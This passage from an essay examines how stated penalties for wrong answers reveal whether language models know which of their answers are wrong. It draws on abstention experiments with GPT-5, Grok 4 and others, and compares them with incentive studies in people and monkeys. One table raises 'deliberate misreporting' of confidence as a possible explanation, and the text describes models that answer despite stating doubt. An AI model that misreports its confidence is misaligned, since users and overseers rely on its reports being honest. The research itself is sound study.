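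*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) came closer to changing the payoffs. It gave three models simple two-way choices, such as whether a sentence was positive or negative, and warned them that one of the two responses carried a high risk. GPT-5 shifted its criterion away from the risky response in all three tasks, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 did so in most cases. But GPT-5's sensitivity also differed between risk conditions, by as much as 41% in one task. Experimenters should therefore measure sensitivity at each penalty rather than assume it stays constant.

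### What the combinations of results support

A well-designed experiment records whether abstention changes with the penalty, which questions the model declines, whether its stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and whether its choices match that confidence. The table lists the most informative combinations of these results.

| Abstention as the penalty rises | What the model declines | Stated confidence | Confidence and choices | Supports | Leaves open |
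|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, near zero | Too little to judge | Uninformative | Little to compare | No usable self-assessment | A sign of error inside the model that reaches neither reports nor choices; indifference to the points |
| Flat, near zero | Too little to judge | Informative | Disagree | A fault in the decision rule | Habit or obedience; a second estimate behind the choices |
| Flat, well above zero | Mostly wrong answers | Informative | Agree at one cut-off only | Self-assessment with a fixed cut-off | Whether any questions lay between the thresholds |
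| Rising | Right and wrong answers alike | Uninformative | Agree or disagree | General caution in response to the stakes | Whether the questions differed enough for any selection to work |
| Rising | Right and wrong answers alike | Informative | Disagree | An estimate that guides reports but not choices | Whether the answers themselves changed with the penalty |
| Rising | Mostly wrong answers | Uninformative | Disagree | An estimate that guides choices but not reports | A habit of sounding sure, or deliberate misreporting |
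| Rising | Mostly wrong answers | Informative | Agree | Usable self-assessment, with guessing due to the usual incentives | Whether the model assesses itself or only how hard the question looks |

The two rows with abstention near zero show why stated confidence is worth collecting. If a model answers every question under every penalty, its choices look the same whether or not it has a usable estimate of its chance of being right, and its stated confidence may be the only outward sign that it does. GPT-5-nano resembles the second row because it usually answered even when its stated confidence was too low to justify answering.

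Whether stated confidence is "informative" should depend on discrimination, meaning how well it separates the questions a model gets right from those it gets wrong. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) illustrates the problem with using accuracy instead. If a model gets 80% of its questions right and always says "yes" when asked whether it knows the answer, its replies about itself are 80% accurate even though it has no self-awareness. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring discrimination, on which a model that always says "yes" scores only 0.5.

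Even if the model behaves ideally, as in the last row, we still don't know whether it is assessing its own knowledge or the general difficulty of the question. Most models do badly on questions about obscure chemists, for example, so a model could decline the right questions by recognising that they are of a hard type, without any information about its own answer. One control is to test whether other models' errors predict the model's abstentions as well as its own errors do. If so, the model may have learned which questions are generally difficult and nothing specific to itself. This may be enough for a user who only wants fewer errors.

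A model can also select poorly when its belief about its chances is correct. If every question in a test really had a 53% chance of being answered correctly, the third model's belief would be right, and no model could do better by choosing among the questions. A researcher who finds poor selection should check whether some other signal, such as agreement between repeated answers, can separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

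### The premises behind a negative result

Suppose a model faces a penalty of 9 and still answers the 30 questions on which it has only a 10% chance. It is tempting to conclude that it doesn't know these answers are probably wrong. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The model understands the scoring rule.
2. It pursues the score.
3. It can apply a threshold to a probability.
4. Its beliefs about its answers do not change with the stakes.

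If all four premises are true, a model with a usable estimate of its chances would decline the 30 questions. This model answers them, so either it has no usable estimate or at least one premise is false.

A successful stakes test is better evidence of self-knowledge than a failed one is of its absence, because interpreting a success doesn't require assuming that the model understood the rule or responded to the points. A model would not pick out 45 of its 47 errors by accident. If it mostly declines questions it would otherwise get wrong, it has some information about which answers are wrong, whatever made it start declining.

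The easiest premise to secure is that the model understands the rule. Kalai and colleagues state the threshold in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to calculate it, though it might still treat the sentence as background rather than as an instruction. An experimenter can also ask the model to explain the rule, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model may explain a rule perfectly and then not use it, just as it may report doubt and then answer anyway.

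Points in a prompt, like a promise of money, may also be worth nothing to a model. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the stated score is the true value of a response, and defend this only as more reasonable than assuming it when the prompt does not mention the scoring. Maniscalco and colleagues insist that a strategy can be optimal only for a particular goal. A model that answers everything could be doing very well at a goal other than maximizing the score, such as giving the user a date when asked for one.

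Changing the stakes can still work as a test even if a model doesn't want points, because the model only needs to treat the scoring rule as an instruction. In the same way, it can write in French when asked without liking French. But a failure then has another possible explanation, since a model that ignores the penalty may be bad at following this kind of instruction. Some models also react more to the wording of an offer than to its size.

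An experimenter can check whether a model is indifferent to points by giving it a decision that requires no self-assessment, such as whether to guess the roll of a fair die when a wrong guess loses 9 points. The guess has a 1 in 6 chance of being right. If the model declines it but still answers questions it has almost no chance of getting right, it probably isn't indifferent to points. Accepting the guess would be a failure unrelated to whether the model knows its limits.

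We also shouldn't require a model to respond perfectly to the stakes, since people don't, even for real money. *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude* found that people moved their criteria in the right direction in every condition, but never far enough to earn the most. In *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory*, participants taking a memory test kept making errors that a simple rule would have avoided, even when the errors had financial consequences. Most relied on their memory instead of adopting the rule, though they had little or no useful memory to go on. A language model that shifts by half the ideal amount may still have a good estimate of its chances.

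A model may judge its answers well and still be unable to apply a threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* tests this by showing a model one of its own answers, the probability that the answer is correct (70%, for instance), and the scoring rule. The model then chooses whether to give the answer or abstain. The paper measures how much the threshold affects this choice, from 0 for a model that ignores it to 1 for a model that follows the rule strictly. Twelve versions of small open models averaged 0.04. The average rose to 0.18 when the prompt left out the question and answer, so seeing a concrete answer seems to make the rule harder to apply. But some of the models relied heavily on their own opinion of the answer and less on the stated probability, so the low average is not purely a failure to apply thresholds.

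Even a model that applies thresholds correctly can look insensitive to penalties if its confidence is inflated, like Model B's. Suppose the model in the worked example had confidence of 99%, 92% and 80% on the three groups, when its real accuracy was 95%, 40% and 10%. It would rank the groups perfectly, but with a penalty of 3 and a threshold of 75% it would answer all 100 questions and score −88, exactly like the model that always answers. With a penalty of 9 it would decline the hardest 30, and with a penalty of 15, which sets the threshold at 93.75%, it would answer only the easy 40. Very large penalties can therefore reveal a good ranking that moderate ones hide. If abstention stays flat even then, inflated confidence becomes a less likely explanation, though a model that reports 100% confidence in every answer would not abstain at any penalty.

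The premise that beliefs stay fixed when the stakes change raises the problem most specific to language models. In a typical perception experiment, the picture on the screen stays the same whatever the payoffs are. A language model writes the answer it then judges, so changing the prompt may change the answer. With a high penalty, the model might reason for longer and find the correct date. Or it might take the penalty as a hint that the questions are tricky and become less confident in correct answers.

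*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) showed how this can upset the analysis, using temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. The paper tested whether raising the temperature would act like a change of payoffs and move only the criterion. Over 168,000 trials with three small models, the criterion moved, but measured discrimination also rose, by between 0.07 and 0.15. The rise did not mean that the models knew more. One model's accuracy fell from 59% to 34%, and its measured discrimination improved because the probabilities it gave to its answers were more widely spread. Temperature is not a stated penalty, but the same problem can arise with any change that affects both the answer and the decision about it.

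The premise has some support, at least for stated confidence, which Wang and colleagues found stayed about the same across penalties from 0.1 to 100. A more secure approach is to fix the answer in advance. The experimenter collects an answer with no penalty, then shows it to the model, announces the penalty, and asks whether to submit it. The drawback is that judging a finished answer may be easier than deciding whether to answer in the first place.

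### Checking that decisions are consistent across thresholds

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* calls a model threshold-compliant if it answers exactly when its own probability of being right exceeds the stated threshold. We cannot observe that probability directly, but we can check whether a model that declines a question at one threshold also declines it at every higher threshold, as compliance requires. For example, if a compliant model declines the question about the chemist at a threshold of 50%, its probability of being right is at most 50%, so it must also decline the question at 75% and 90%.

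This check requires only the model's decisions on the same questions at several thresholds, without an answer key or a measure of confidence. It is also stricter than comparing totals, which can fall as expected when the threshold rises even if decisions on individual questions are inconsistent. For example, a model might answer 60 questions at a threshold of 50% and 40 at a threshold of 75%. If it declined 15 of those 40 at the lower threshold, no fixed set of beliefs can explain its decisions.

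Passing the consistency check is necessary for compliance but not sufficient, and it is no evidence that a model chooses well which questions to decline. A model that always answers passes, and so does one that always abstains. The third model in the worked example also passes, although it cannot tell which of its answers are wrong. So would a model that declined the longest questions first and then shorter ones as the threshold rose.

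Failing the check is more informative than passing it, but it does not always mean that the model is ignoring the rule. In 12 versions of small open models tested at five thresholds, answers broke the condition on an average of 13.5% of questions, and on 40% in the worst case. One possible reason is that stating the threshold changed the models' beliefs. The check assumes that beliefs stay fixed, so it would not apply in that case.

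Another possible explanation is noise. If a model should answer a certain question at all five thresholds but declines by mistake 5% of the time, it will break the condition on about 18% of such questions, because a single slip followed by an answer at any higher threshold is enough. A model that tossed a coin each time would break it on 81%. The models in this study always chose their most probable next token, so repeating an identical prompt should give the same decision. But changing "50%" to "75%" changes the wording as well as the stakes, and may tip a close decision either way. An experimenter can estimate this effect by rewording the prompt while keeping the same threshold. If the decisions reverse just as often, the inconsistencies are poor evidence about how the model responds to the stakes.

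## Incentive tests of self-knowledge in people and animals

The idea of changing the stakes to tell ignorance from reluctance comes from experiments on people and animals. These experiments gave subjects real money or food, but most of the other assumptions needed to interpret a negative result caused problems there too.

### Five dollars for two hands, two dollars for one

The neurologist V. S. Ramachandran (1995) tested whether patients with anosognosia, who denied that their left arm was paralysed, had hidden knowledge of the paralysis. Some people with amnesia similarly act on memories they cannot report. He let the patients choose between a one-handed task, such as stacking blocks, and a two-handed task, such as tying a shoe, with a larger prize for the two-handed task (for example, $5 instead of $2). A patient with hidden knowledge of the paralysis would do better to choose the one-handed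 task.

The patients with anosognosia chose the two-handed task, while stroke patients who acknowledged their paralysis chose the one-handed task. The denial therefore affected a choice that could cost the patients money, as well as what they told the examiner. Embarrassment is also a poor explanation, since someone hiding a paralysed arm would be unlikely to volunteer to tie a shoe in front of a doctor.

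The choice is weaker evidence of how sure the patients were. If a patient is certain to finish the blocks and has a probability *p* of tying the shoe, the two-handed task is worth 5*p* dollars on average, which is more than $2 if *p* is above 40%. A patient who gave himself a 50% chance would choose the same task as one who had no doubts. Raising the smaller prize to $4 would move the cut-off to 80% and might expose such doubts.

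The experiment also does not rule out knowledge that affects neither speech nor deliberate choice. One patient later claimed to have tied the shoe "with both hands", which is an odd detail to stress for someone who has never doubted that both hands work. Clinicians who watched patients attempt movements found signs of implicit knowledge of the weakness in 24% of them. Several patients also kept claiming to have moved the arm after they began to admit that it was paralysed. What patients say, choose and do can be inconsistent, as Elga and Rayo's access tables would lead us to expect. Cocchini and colleagues later built on Ramachandran's idea with a test that asks patients how difficult various tasks are, instead of asking about their disability. Patients do not have to admit anything in this test, but they have no money at stake.

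### Paying poor performers to judge themselves accurately

Healthy people misjudge themselves as well. Kruger and Dunning (1999) found that students who scored in the bottom quarter on tests of grammar, logic and humour tended to place themselves above the 60th percentile. They argued that writing a grammatical sentence takes the same skill as recognising one, so people who lack it make mistakes and cannot see them. But poor performers also have the most to lose by admitting how badly they did. In *Why the unskilled are unaware*, Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues (2008) offered rewards for accurate self-assessment to test whether poor performers could judge themselves accurately but were unwilling to.

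Forty-six people at a shooting competition were paid $5 to take a ten-question test on firearms and rate their confidence in each answer. Some, chosen at random, could double the fee if their average confidence came within 5% of their actual score. The group's average confidence was 28 percentage points too high, and the bonus did not reduce the error. If anything, the weakest performers became more overconfident with the bonus on offer, though this effect was only marginally significant.

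The next experiment raised the prize to $100. After 57 students had taken a 20-question test of logical reasoning, the experimenter told those in the paid group that they would win the money if they guessed their own score exactly, and showed them a small pile of hundred-dollar bills. The students had already finished the test, so the offer could change only their self-assessments. Nobody won the $100, but two students came close enough to win a smaller prize.

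Even a student with perfect self-knowledge could easily miss the $100 prize. A student who is certain of ten answers and knows that the other ten are blind guesses among five options should predict a score of 12. That prediction would be exactly right only about 30% of the time, because luck decides how many guesses succeed. It would be within one question, roughly what the smaller prize required, about 77% of the time. The scarcity of smaller prizes is therefore better evidence about students' self-knowledge than the results for the $100 prize.

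A third experiment replaced money with social pressure. Some of the 42 students expected a professor to interview them about the reasons for their answers. These students were slightly more confident than the others, and the weakest among them were again less accurate in judging how they compared with their peers.

These results count against the idea that poor performers know their scores and are too proud to report them. However, the groups were small. The bottom quarter at the shooting competition had eight people, split between the paid and unpaid conditions, so a moderate benefit from payment could easily have gone unnoticed. The bonuses also rewarded calibration, not discrimination. At the shooting competition, Model A would have won the bonus even though its confidence did not separate its right answers from its wrong ones at all, while Model B, whose confidence separated them perfectly,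 would have won nothing.

Critics have disputed whether unskilled people are especially bad at judging their own performance. Krueger and Mueller argued in 2002 that if everyone estimates their performance with some error, and most people think they are above average, the lowest scorers will automatically overestimate themselves. Burson, Larrick and Klayman found in 2006 that on tasks that seemed hard, poor performers looked accurate and top performers underrated themselves. Ehrlinger and colleagues replied with data from a debating tournament, where correcting for unreliable scores reduced the weakest debaters' overestimate only from 2.0 points to 1.9. Paying people cannot settle this dispute, because payment should fail to improve their estimates whether people at every level are equally bad at judging themselves or a lack of skill keeps the unskilled from seeing their errors. In both cases,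 the error looks more like an inability to judge oneself than concealment.

### Paying for political facts

Payment did change answers to questions about politics. Surveys in the United States have long found that Democrats and Republicans disagree about plain facts. By 1988, unemployment had fallen from 7.1% to 5.5% under Ronald Reagan. Over 80% of strong Republicans told a national survey that unemployment had improved since 1980, but only about 30% of strong Democrats said so. The two sides may have believed different things, or they may have given answers that flattered their party, which political scientists call cheerleading.

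Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, asked 618 people in 2004 and 1,511 in 2008 five questions about the economy, such as what the unemployment rate was. Randomly chosen respondents earned $1 for each correct answer in 2004 and $2 in 2008. In 2008, another group received no payment, only a message explaining that the questions had right and wrong answers and asking them to be as accurate as they could. Time limits made it hard to look up answers. Because George W. Bush was president, errors that made the economy look worse usually flattered the Democratic Party, and errors that made it look better usually flattered the Republican Party. The study measured bias as the percentage of errors that flattered the respondent's own party minus the percentage that did the opposite.

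| Condition in 2008 | Flattering errors | Correct | Unflattering errors | Bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No incentive | 38.3% | 33.2% | 28.4% | 9.9 |
| $2 per correct answer | 34.1% | 35.7% | 30.3% | 3.8 |
| Unpaid appeal | 34.9% | 33.5% | 31.6% | 3.4 |

Asking people to take care worked as well as paying them, which suggests that many had treated factual questions as invitations to give an opinion. That is closer to misunderstanding a question than to hiding the answer. The request also hardly changed the share of correct answers. Most of the change came from people making fewer errors that flattered their party and more unflattering ones, so the result doesn't show that they had known the right figures. They may have been guessing in their party's favour, and then guessed more evenly when asked to take care.

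There is better evidence that the money brought out some real information. Across both surveys, payment raised the share of correct answers from 32.3% to 36.5% and cut the bias from 11.5 points to 6.1. In 2008, incentives reduced bias among people who knew more about politics in general but made no difference to those who knew little. We would expect this pattern if a reward can only bring out what people already know or can work out.

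Prior and colleagues did not offer "don't know" as an option. Suppose a Democrat has no idea what the unemployment rate is under a Republican president. If a high figure and a low one seem equally likely to be right, payment for correct answers gives no reason to avoid the high one, which embarrasses the president. The partisan gap that remains after payment may therefore still include cheerleading. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, addressed this problem by also paying people to say "don't know". For example, if a correct answer earned $1 and "don't know" earned 25 cents, someone guessing blindly among five options would expect to earn 20 cents and would do better to admit ignorance.

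Small payments of both kinds sharply reduced the gap between the parties. Bullock and colleagues also concluded that people often recognise their own lack of knowledge. That conclusion bears more directly on self-knowledge than the other political results do, because paying only for correct answers tests what people believe about the economy, not what they believe about their own answers.

Later work found that more of the disagreement is sincere. In *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information‐Seeking Behavior* (2021), Peterson and Iyengar paid for correct answers and let respondents search for information before each question. Cheerleading inflated the partisan gaps only modestly, and payment did not make the two sides' choices of information source more alike. In a follow-up on COVID-19, the two sides disagreed just as much when knowingly giving a wrong answer cost them money.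 Peterson cautioned, in PsyPost's *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading* (2020), that higher costs of being wrong might shrink the gaps further on other topics. The effect of payment does seem to depend on the subject. In other experiments, it reduced partisan differences by about 30% when people judged whether news headlines were true, and by about 70% when they forecast inflation.

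A gap that remains despite payment does not have to come from missing information. The Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?* describes an experiment that randomly assigned people to teams. People more readily accepted information that favoured their own team, and prior knowledge cannot explain the difference because the assignment was random. Motivation can therefore shape a belief before anyone asks about it. Payment offered when someone answers comes too late to undo this, so the person honestly reports a biased belief.

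### Monkeys that may decline a memory test

When people are paid for saying "don't know", declining to answer does not prove ignorance. A cautious person may take a certain 25 cents despite having a good chance of earning a dollar by answering. To find out how people or animals would have answered the questions they decline, an experimenter has to give them some questions they can't decline.

Robert Hampton (2001) used incentives to test self-knowledge in rhesus monkeys. A monkey saw a picture on a screen, and the test was to pick it out from four pictures after a delay. On most trials, the monkey could first choose whether to take the test. A correct response earned a peanut, a wrong one earned nothing, and declining earned an ordinary food pellet, which monkeys like less than peanuts. On the remaining trials, the monkey had to take the test. The monkeys were more accurate on the tests they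 chose than on the tests they had to take.

A made-up example shows why the comparison matters. Suppose a monkey remembers 60% of the pictures and picks blindly among the four the rest of the time. On forced tests it will be right 70% of the time, because a quarter of its blind picks succeed. If it declines exactly when it has forgotten, it will be right on every test it chooses. If it declines 40% of the tests at random, it will still be right on only 70% of the rest. The two accuracies also reveal how the monkey would have done on the tests it declined:

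accuracy on declined tests = (forced accuracy − share chosen × chosen accuracy) / share declined.

For the monkey that declines when it has forgotten, this gives (0.70 − 0.60 × 1)/0.40 = 0.25, the accuracy expected from random guessing. Similarly, researchers can compare a language model's accuracy on the questions it answers under a penalty with its accuracy when it has to answer them all. The calculation assumes that forced and chosen tests are otherwise alike. If monkeys try less hard when they have no choice, forced accuracy will be too low and they will seem better at judging when to decline than they are.

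A more serious objection is that a monkey does thousands of trials for food, so it could learn when declining earns more food without knowing anything about its own memory. For example, long delays lead to more errors, so a monkey that learned to decline after long delays would be more accurate on chosen tests than on forced ones. The same goes for any other visible sign of a hard test. In *Rhesus monkeys generalize metacognitive responding across perceptual and memory tasks*, Brown calls such signs public cues, because an onlooker could use them too, and contrasts them with private cues such as a feeling of uncertainty.

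Experimenters have tried to remove the public cues. Comparing chosen and forced tests after the same delay rules out the delay as an explanation. Hampton's monkeys also had to decide before the four pictures appeared, so they could not react to how hard the test looked. Hampton (2019) reports that choosing improves monkeys' accuracy more when the test is already in view than when they must decide beforehand. Part of the skill monkeys show in easier versions of the experiment may therefore come from looking at the test.

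According to the review *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, monkeys also tend to decline the test when the experimenter has shown them no picture to remember. An animal that checks its memory should do this, but the monkey could also simply notice that there was no picture. Visible cues are a less likely explanation for Brown's finding that monkeys carried the habit of declining from perceptual tests to memory tests, where the visible signs of difficulty are different. She regards her results as provisional evidence for a private cue that works across tasks. In *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, monkeys also avoided the harder tests when they had to remember the order of events rather than a single item.

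A monkey could use even a private cue without reflecting on its memory. Through ordinary reward learning, it could learn to decline when its memory is faint, just as it could learn to decline when it sees a coloured light. Whether this counts as self-knowledge depends partly on the definition. Under the five conditions for an honest admission, it would count as access, because information about the monkey's own state guides its choice.

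Failures are as hard to interpret in animals as in people. Pigeons have not reliably shown this kind of self-knowledge. In one betting version of the task, most monkeys placed much the same bet on every trial, whatever their chance of being right. They may have been unable to judge their memories, or they may have had no need to because a steady bet earned them enough food.

The monkeys received peanuts, and a student who named the right score would have received $100. Their failures are therefore stronger evidence that they lacked self-knowledge than a language model's failures are, because the model never receives the points its prompt offers. The lack of real rewards also makes a model's success somewhat easier to interpret. If each question comes in a separate conversation and the model's weights stay fixed, the model cannot learn during the test which questions are better to decline.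 But it may have learned this earlier, in training, when rewards did change its weights.

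## Raising the stated penalty for wrong answers

When a language model takes a test, the only stakes are the points described in the prompt. Changing that description changed which questions models answered in some experiments but had almost no effect in others.

### Four leading models and a stated threshold

Kalai and colleagues gave the 4,326 short factual questions of SimpleQA to four leading models in February 2026. In one condition, the prompt contained only the question. In others, it also included a threshold of 50%, 75% or 90%, an instruction to abstain if the model's probability of being right was lower, and a matching reward for abstaining. These rewards are equivalent to penalties of 1, 3 and 9 for wrong answers. In the last condition, wrong answers had no penalty, and the prompt included an instruction never to abstain.

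Abstention rose with the threshold in all cases but one. The table shows the results at a penalty of 1, where the net score is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones. All figures are per 100 questions.

| Model | Released | Right, scoring not stated | Right, told to guess | Net score, penalty not stated | Net score, penalty stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 71 | 71 | 43 | 46 |
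| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 49 | 50 | 5 | 18 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 49 | 49 | 2 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 37 | 46 | 7 | 14 |

Stating the penalty raised Grok 4's net score from 2 to 22. Withholding answers at random could not have done this, because it removes right and wrong answers in proportion and so moves the net score towards zero. Withholding a random half, for example, would have lowered the score from 2 to 1. The rise of 20 means that Grok 4's wrong answers fell by 20 more than its right ones did. The penalty might also have made Grok 4 reason for longer and answer better, but mentioning the scoring did not by itself improve its answers, since its accuracy was 49% both with no scoring rule and when told to guess.

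At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero, which is worse than answering "I don't know" to every question. Kalai and colleagues call this strong overconfidence, though the models could also be adjusting too little to the penalty when they decide whether to answer.

With a stated penalty of 1, the safeguard described earlier, in which a model abstains if its two answers are inconsistent, raised GPT-5's net score from 18 to 30 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 46 to 55. Without a penalty, the models instead picked the better of their two answers, which added only one or two points of accuracy. For GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, a second answer was much more useful for detecting errors than for correcting them.

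Claude Opus 4.5 was the only one of the four models that often abstained when the prompt did not mention scoring. Judging from its scores, it got 37 questions in 100 right and 30 wrong, and declined 33. When told to guess, it got 46 right. If the 9 extra correct answers came from the 33 questions it had declined, its accuracy was about 27% on those questions and 55% on those it had chosen to answer. Hampton compared monkeys' accuracy on chosen and forced tests in the same way.

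### What GPT-5-mini chose to withhold

Kalai and colleagues published fuller figures for two smaller OpenAI models, o4-mini (April 2025) and GPT-5-mini (released 7 August 2025, according to the research group Epoch AI).

| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, scoring not stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, scoring not stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
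| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

With no scoring rule, GPT-5-mini answered 36.8% of the questions. Its accuracy on them was

16.0 / (16.0 + 20.8) = 43%.

The instruction to guess made it answer another 61.7% of the questions, and its right answers rose by 5.8 percentage points. If its results on the first group stayed the same, its accuracy on the questions it had previously declined was

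(21.8 − 16.0) / (63.2 − 1.5) = 9%.

GPT-5-mini was therefore almost five times as accurate on the questions it chose to answer as on those it declined. If it had chosen the same number at random, it would have given about 8 right answers and 29 wrong ones per 100 questions, instead of 16 and 21. It gave 73% of the right answers it was capable of and 27% of the wrong ones, which corresponds to a sensitivity (d′ in signal detection theory) of about 1.2. This is far below the 2.3 of the informed model in the earlier worked example, but well above zero, the value for a model that declines questions at random.

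These results are good evidence that GPT-5-mini had usable information about which questions it would get wrong, and they show that this information affected its choices without any promise of points. The model appears to meet the first two of the five conditions for an honest admission, information and access. It is less clear whether its confidence was correctly scaled or whether it would respond correctly to a penalty, because the published runs for this model include no penalty above zero.

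GPT-5-mini might still have been recognising obscure questions rather than gaps in its own knowledge. One SimpleQA question, for example, asks in which years the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president, and gives his 13-word full name. The results for o4-mini could help distinguish these explanations, since it answered nearly every question and was right about 20% of the time. If o4-mini was also right on only about 9% of the questions GPT-5-mini declined, those questions were probably hard for both models. If it was right on closer to 20% of them, GPT-5-mini had probably detected gaps in its own knowledge.

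The 9% also depends on comparing two separate runs, and several differences between them could distort it:

- The answers may have changed. Each figure averages two replies per question, and the model may have answered a question in one reply and declined it in the other. If accuracy on the first group slipped from 43% to 38% when the model was told to guess, its accuracy on the declined questions would be about 13% instead of 9%. Even if every right answer in the second run came from the declined questions, its accuracy on them would be only 35%.
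- The model may have tried less hard. An invitation to guess could lead it to reason for less time, just as monkeys might make less effort on tests they cannot decline. The 9% would then be too low.
- The grader may have counted some attempts as abstentions. GPT-4.1, which marked the replies, could have treated a vague or hedged answer as a refusal. Some of the 63.2% might then be weak attempts, and not decisions to decline.

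None of these seems large enough to explain the whole difference between 43% and 9%, though together they make the 9% a rough estimate.

The same calculation is not useful for o4-mini, because it rarely abstained in either run. Testing whether o4-mini had the same information as GPT-5-mini would require a penalty large enough to make o4-mini abstain on many questions.

When told to guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% of the questions right and o4-mini got 20.2%, so the two models seem to know about equally many of the facts tested. Without that instruction, GPT-5-mini declined 63% of the questions and o4-mini declined 3%. Most of the difference between their error rates on the ordinary test therefore comes from which questions they answer rather than how much they know.

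### Penalties that had almost no effect

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found that models responded much less to a stated penalty. They gave 11 models school mathematics problems (GSM8K), questions from medical licensing exams (MedQA) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). The prompts allowed abstention, asked the model to maximize its expected score, and stated a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of the questions and got more than 10% wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-Reasoner, all either reasoning models or tuned for reasoning, were among the least responsive.

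A model that gets 90% right and 10% wrong earns an average of 0.8 points per question at a penalty of 1, but loses an average of 9.1 at a penalty of 100. Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that the models answer because training has ingrained the habit, not because they lack a capability. They noticed that the models sometimes reasoned about their uncertainty and then answered anyway, which supports this view. The flat abstention rate does not establish it, because the threshold for answering at a penalty of 100 is 99%, and a model that was 99.5% confident in every answer would also answer everything.

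Abstention may have risen in Kalai and colleagues' experiment and not in this one because the questions differed. A model can try to work out a mathematics problem, and one of the few options in a multiple-choice question is always right, but a model cannot work out a date it has forgotten. The prompts may also have mattered. Kalai and colleagues gave the threshold and told the model to abstain below it, while Mohamadi and colleagues left the model to derive the threshold from the penalty. The models also differed. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* found that stating the threshold barely changed the behavior of small open models, so stating it is not always enough.

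A penalty can also be too small to give a model any reason to abstain. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) removed the right option from multiple-choice questions without telling the model. The prompt offered 4 points for a right answer and stated a penalty of 0.5, 1 or 2 for a wrong one, so answering is worthwhile if the chance of being right is above 11%, 20% or 33% respectively. If three options remain and the model assumes that one of them is right, its best guess seems to have at least a 33% chance, so answering looks worthwhile, or at worst neutral, even at the largest penalty. A model that keeps answering on this assumption has failed to notice that the right option is missing, but its response to the stakes may be sensible.

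### Answering, estimating and betting as separate tasks

Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, examined where models go wrong in deciding whether to answer or refuse. They tested versions of six models from July to October 2024: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The questions came from MedQA, GPQA and MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. Each question had four options, and refusing to answer always earned 0.

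| Points if right | Points if wrong | Answering pays above | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −8 | 89% | Answer only when very sure |
| 1 | −4 | 80% | Answer only when fairly sure |
| 4 | −1 | 20% | Always answer |
| 8 | −1 | 11% | Always answer |
| 0 | −1 | Never | Always refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 0% | Always answer |

Always answering is best in the third and fourth rows because even a blind guess among four options has a 25% chance of being right.

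The fifth row is especially informative because it requires almost no self-assessment. A right answer earns nothing and a wrong answer loses a point, so a model should refuse whether or not it knows which of its answers are weak. The only exception is a model that is completely certain, for which answering and refusing score the same. Yet the models refused only 6% to 42% of the GPQA questions. They also refused some questions when a wrong answer carried no penalty.

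Wu and colleagues then offered the same payoffs in a pure gamble. The model could pick one of four boxes, one of which held a prize, or walk away. When a right choice earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, the models walked away 93% to 99% of the time across 100 rewordings of the game. Like the bet on a fair die suggested earlier, this game tests whether models understand the payoffs and act on them. The models did both, so indifference to points is unlikely to explain their choices on the exam questions.

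Next, the researchers split the task into three steps: answer the question, estimate the probability that the answer is right, and use that estimate and the payoffs to decide whether to submit it. In one version, the model did all three steps in a single reply. In the other, called prompt chaining, each step was a separate request that included the previous step's result. The table shows scores for the payoffs of 1 and −8, on a scale where a perfect performance scores 1 and refusing everything scores 0.

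| Model and test | Payoffs not stated | Payoffs stated | Three steps, one reply | Three separate requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, MedQA | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o, MMLU | −0.12 | −0.08 | −0.17 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o, GPQA | −3.34 | −3.21 | −3.29 | −0.05 |
| Average of six, MedQA | −0.62 | −0.57 | −0.60 | −0.16 |
| Average of six, MMLU | −0.41 | −0.36 | −0.39 | 0.01 |
| Average of six, GPQA | −3.66 | −3.47 | −3.43 | −1.31 |

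Stating the payoffs and listing the steps in one prompt each helped very little, but putting the steps in separate requests helped a great deal. The first request was identical to the prompt without the payoffs, so the penalty could not affect the answers themselves. The gain came from the model's choice of which answers to withhold.

The answers GPT-4o withheld on MedQA must have been disproportionately wrong, because its score rose from 0.15 to 0.48, and withholding answers at random would have moved it towards zero. On MMLU at the milder penalty of 4, all six models started above zero and finished higher, so each must have had some information about its own errors. The GPQA results are weaker evidence because scores there were so far below zero that refusing questions at random would also have raised them.

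Wu and colleagues conclude that the models had the necessary abilities but failed to combine them, which they call a failure of compositional generalization. The results on MMLU support this. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 20 percentage points both in a single reply and in separate requests. But with separate requests, the share of replies in which the model worked out the expected value of answering rose from 11% to 54%, and the average score rose from −0.39 to 0.01. In the single reply, the model gave a similarly calibrated confidence estimate but seldom used it to decide whether to answer. Of the five conditions, this points to the decision rule rather than missing information.

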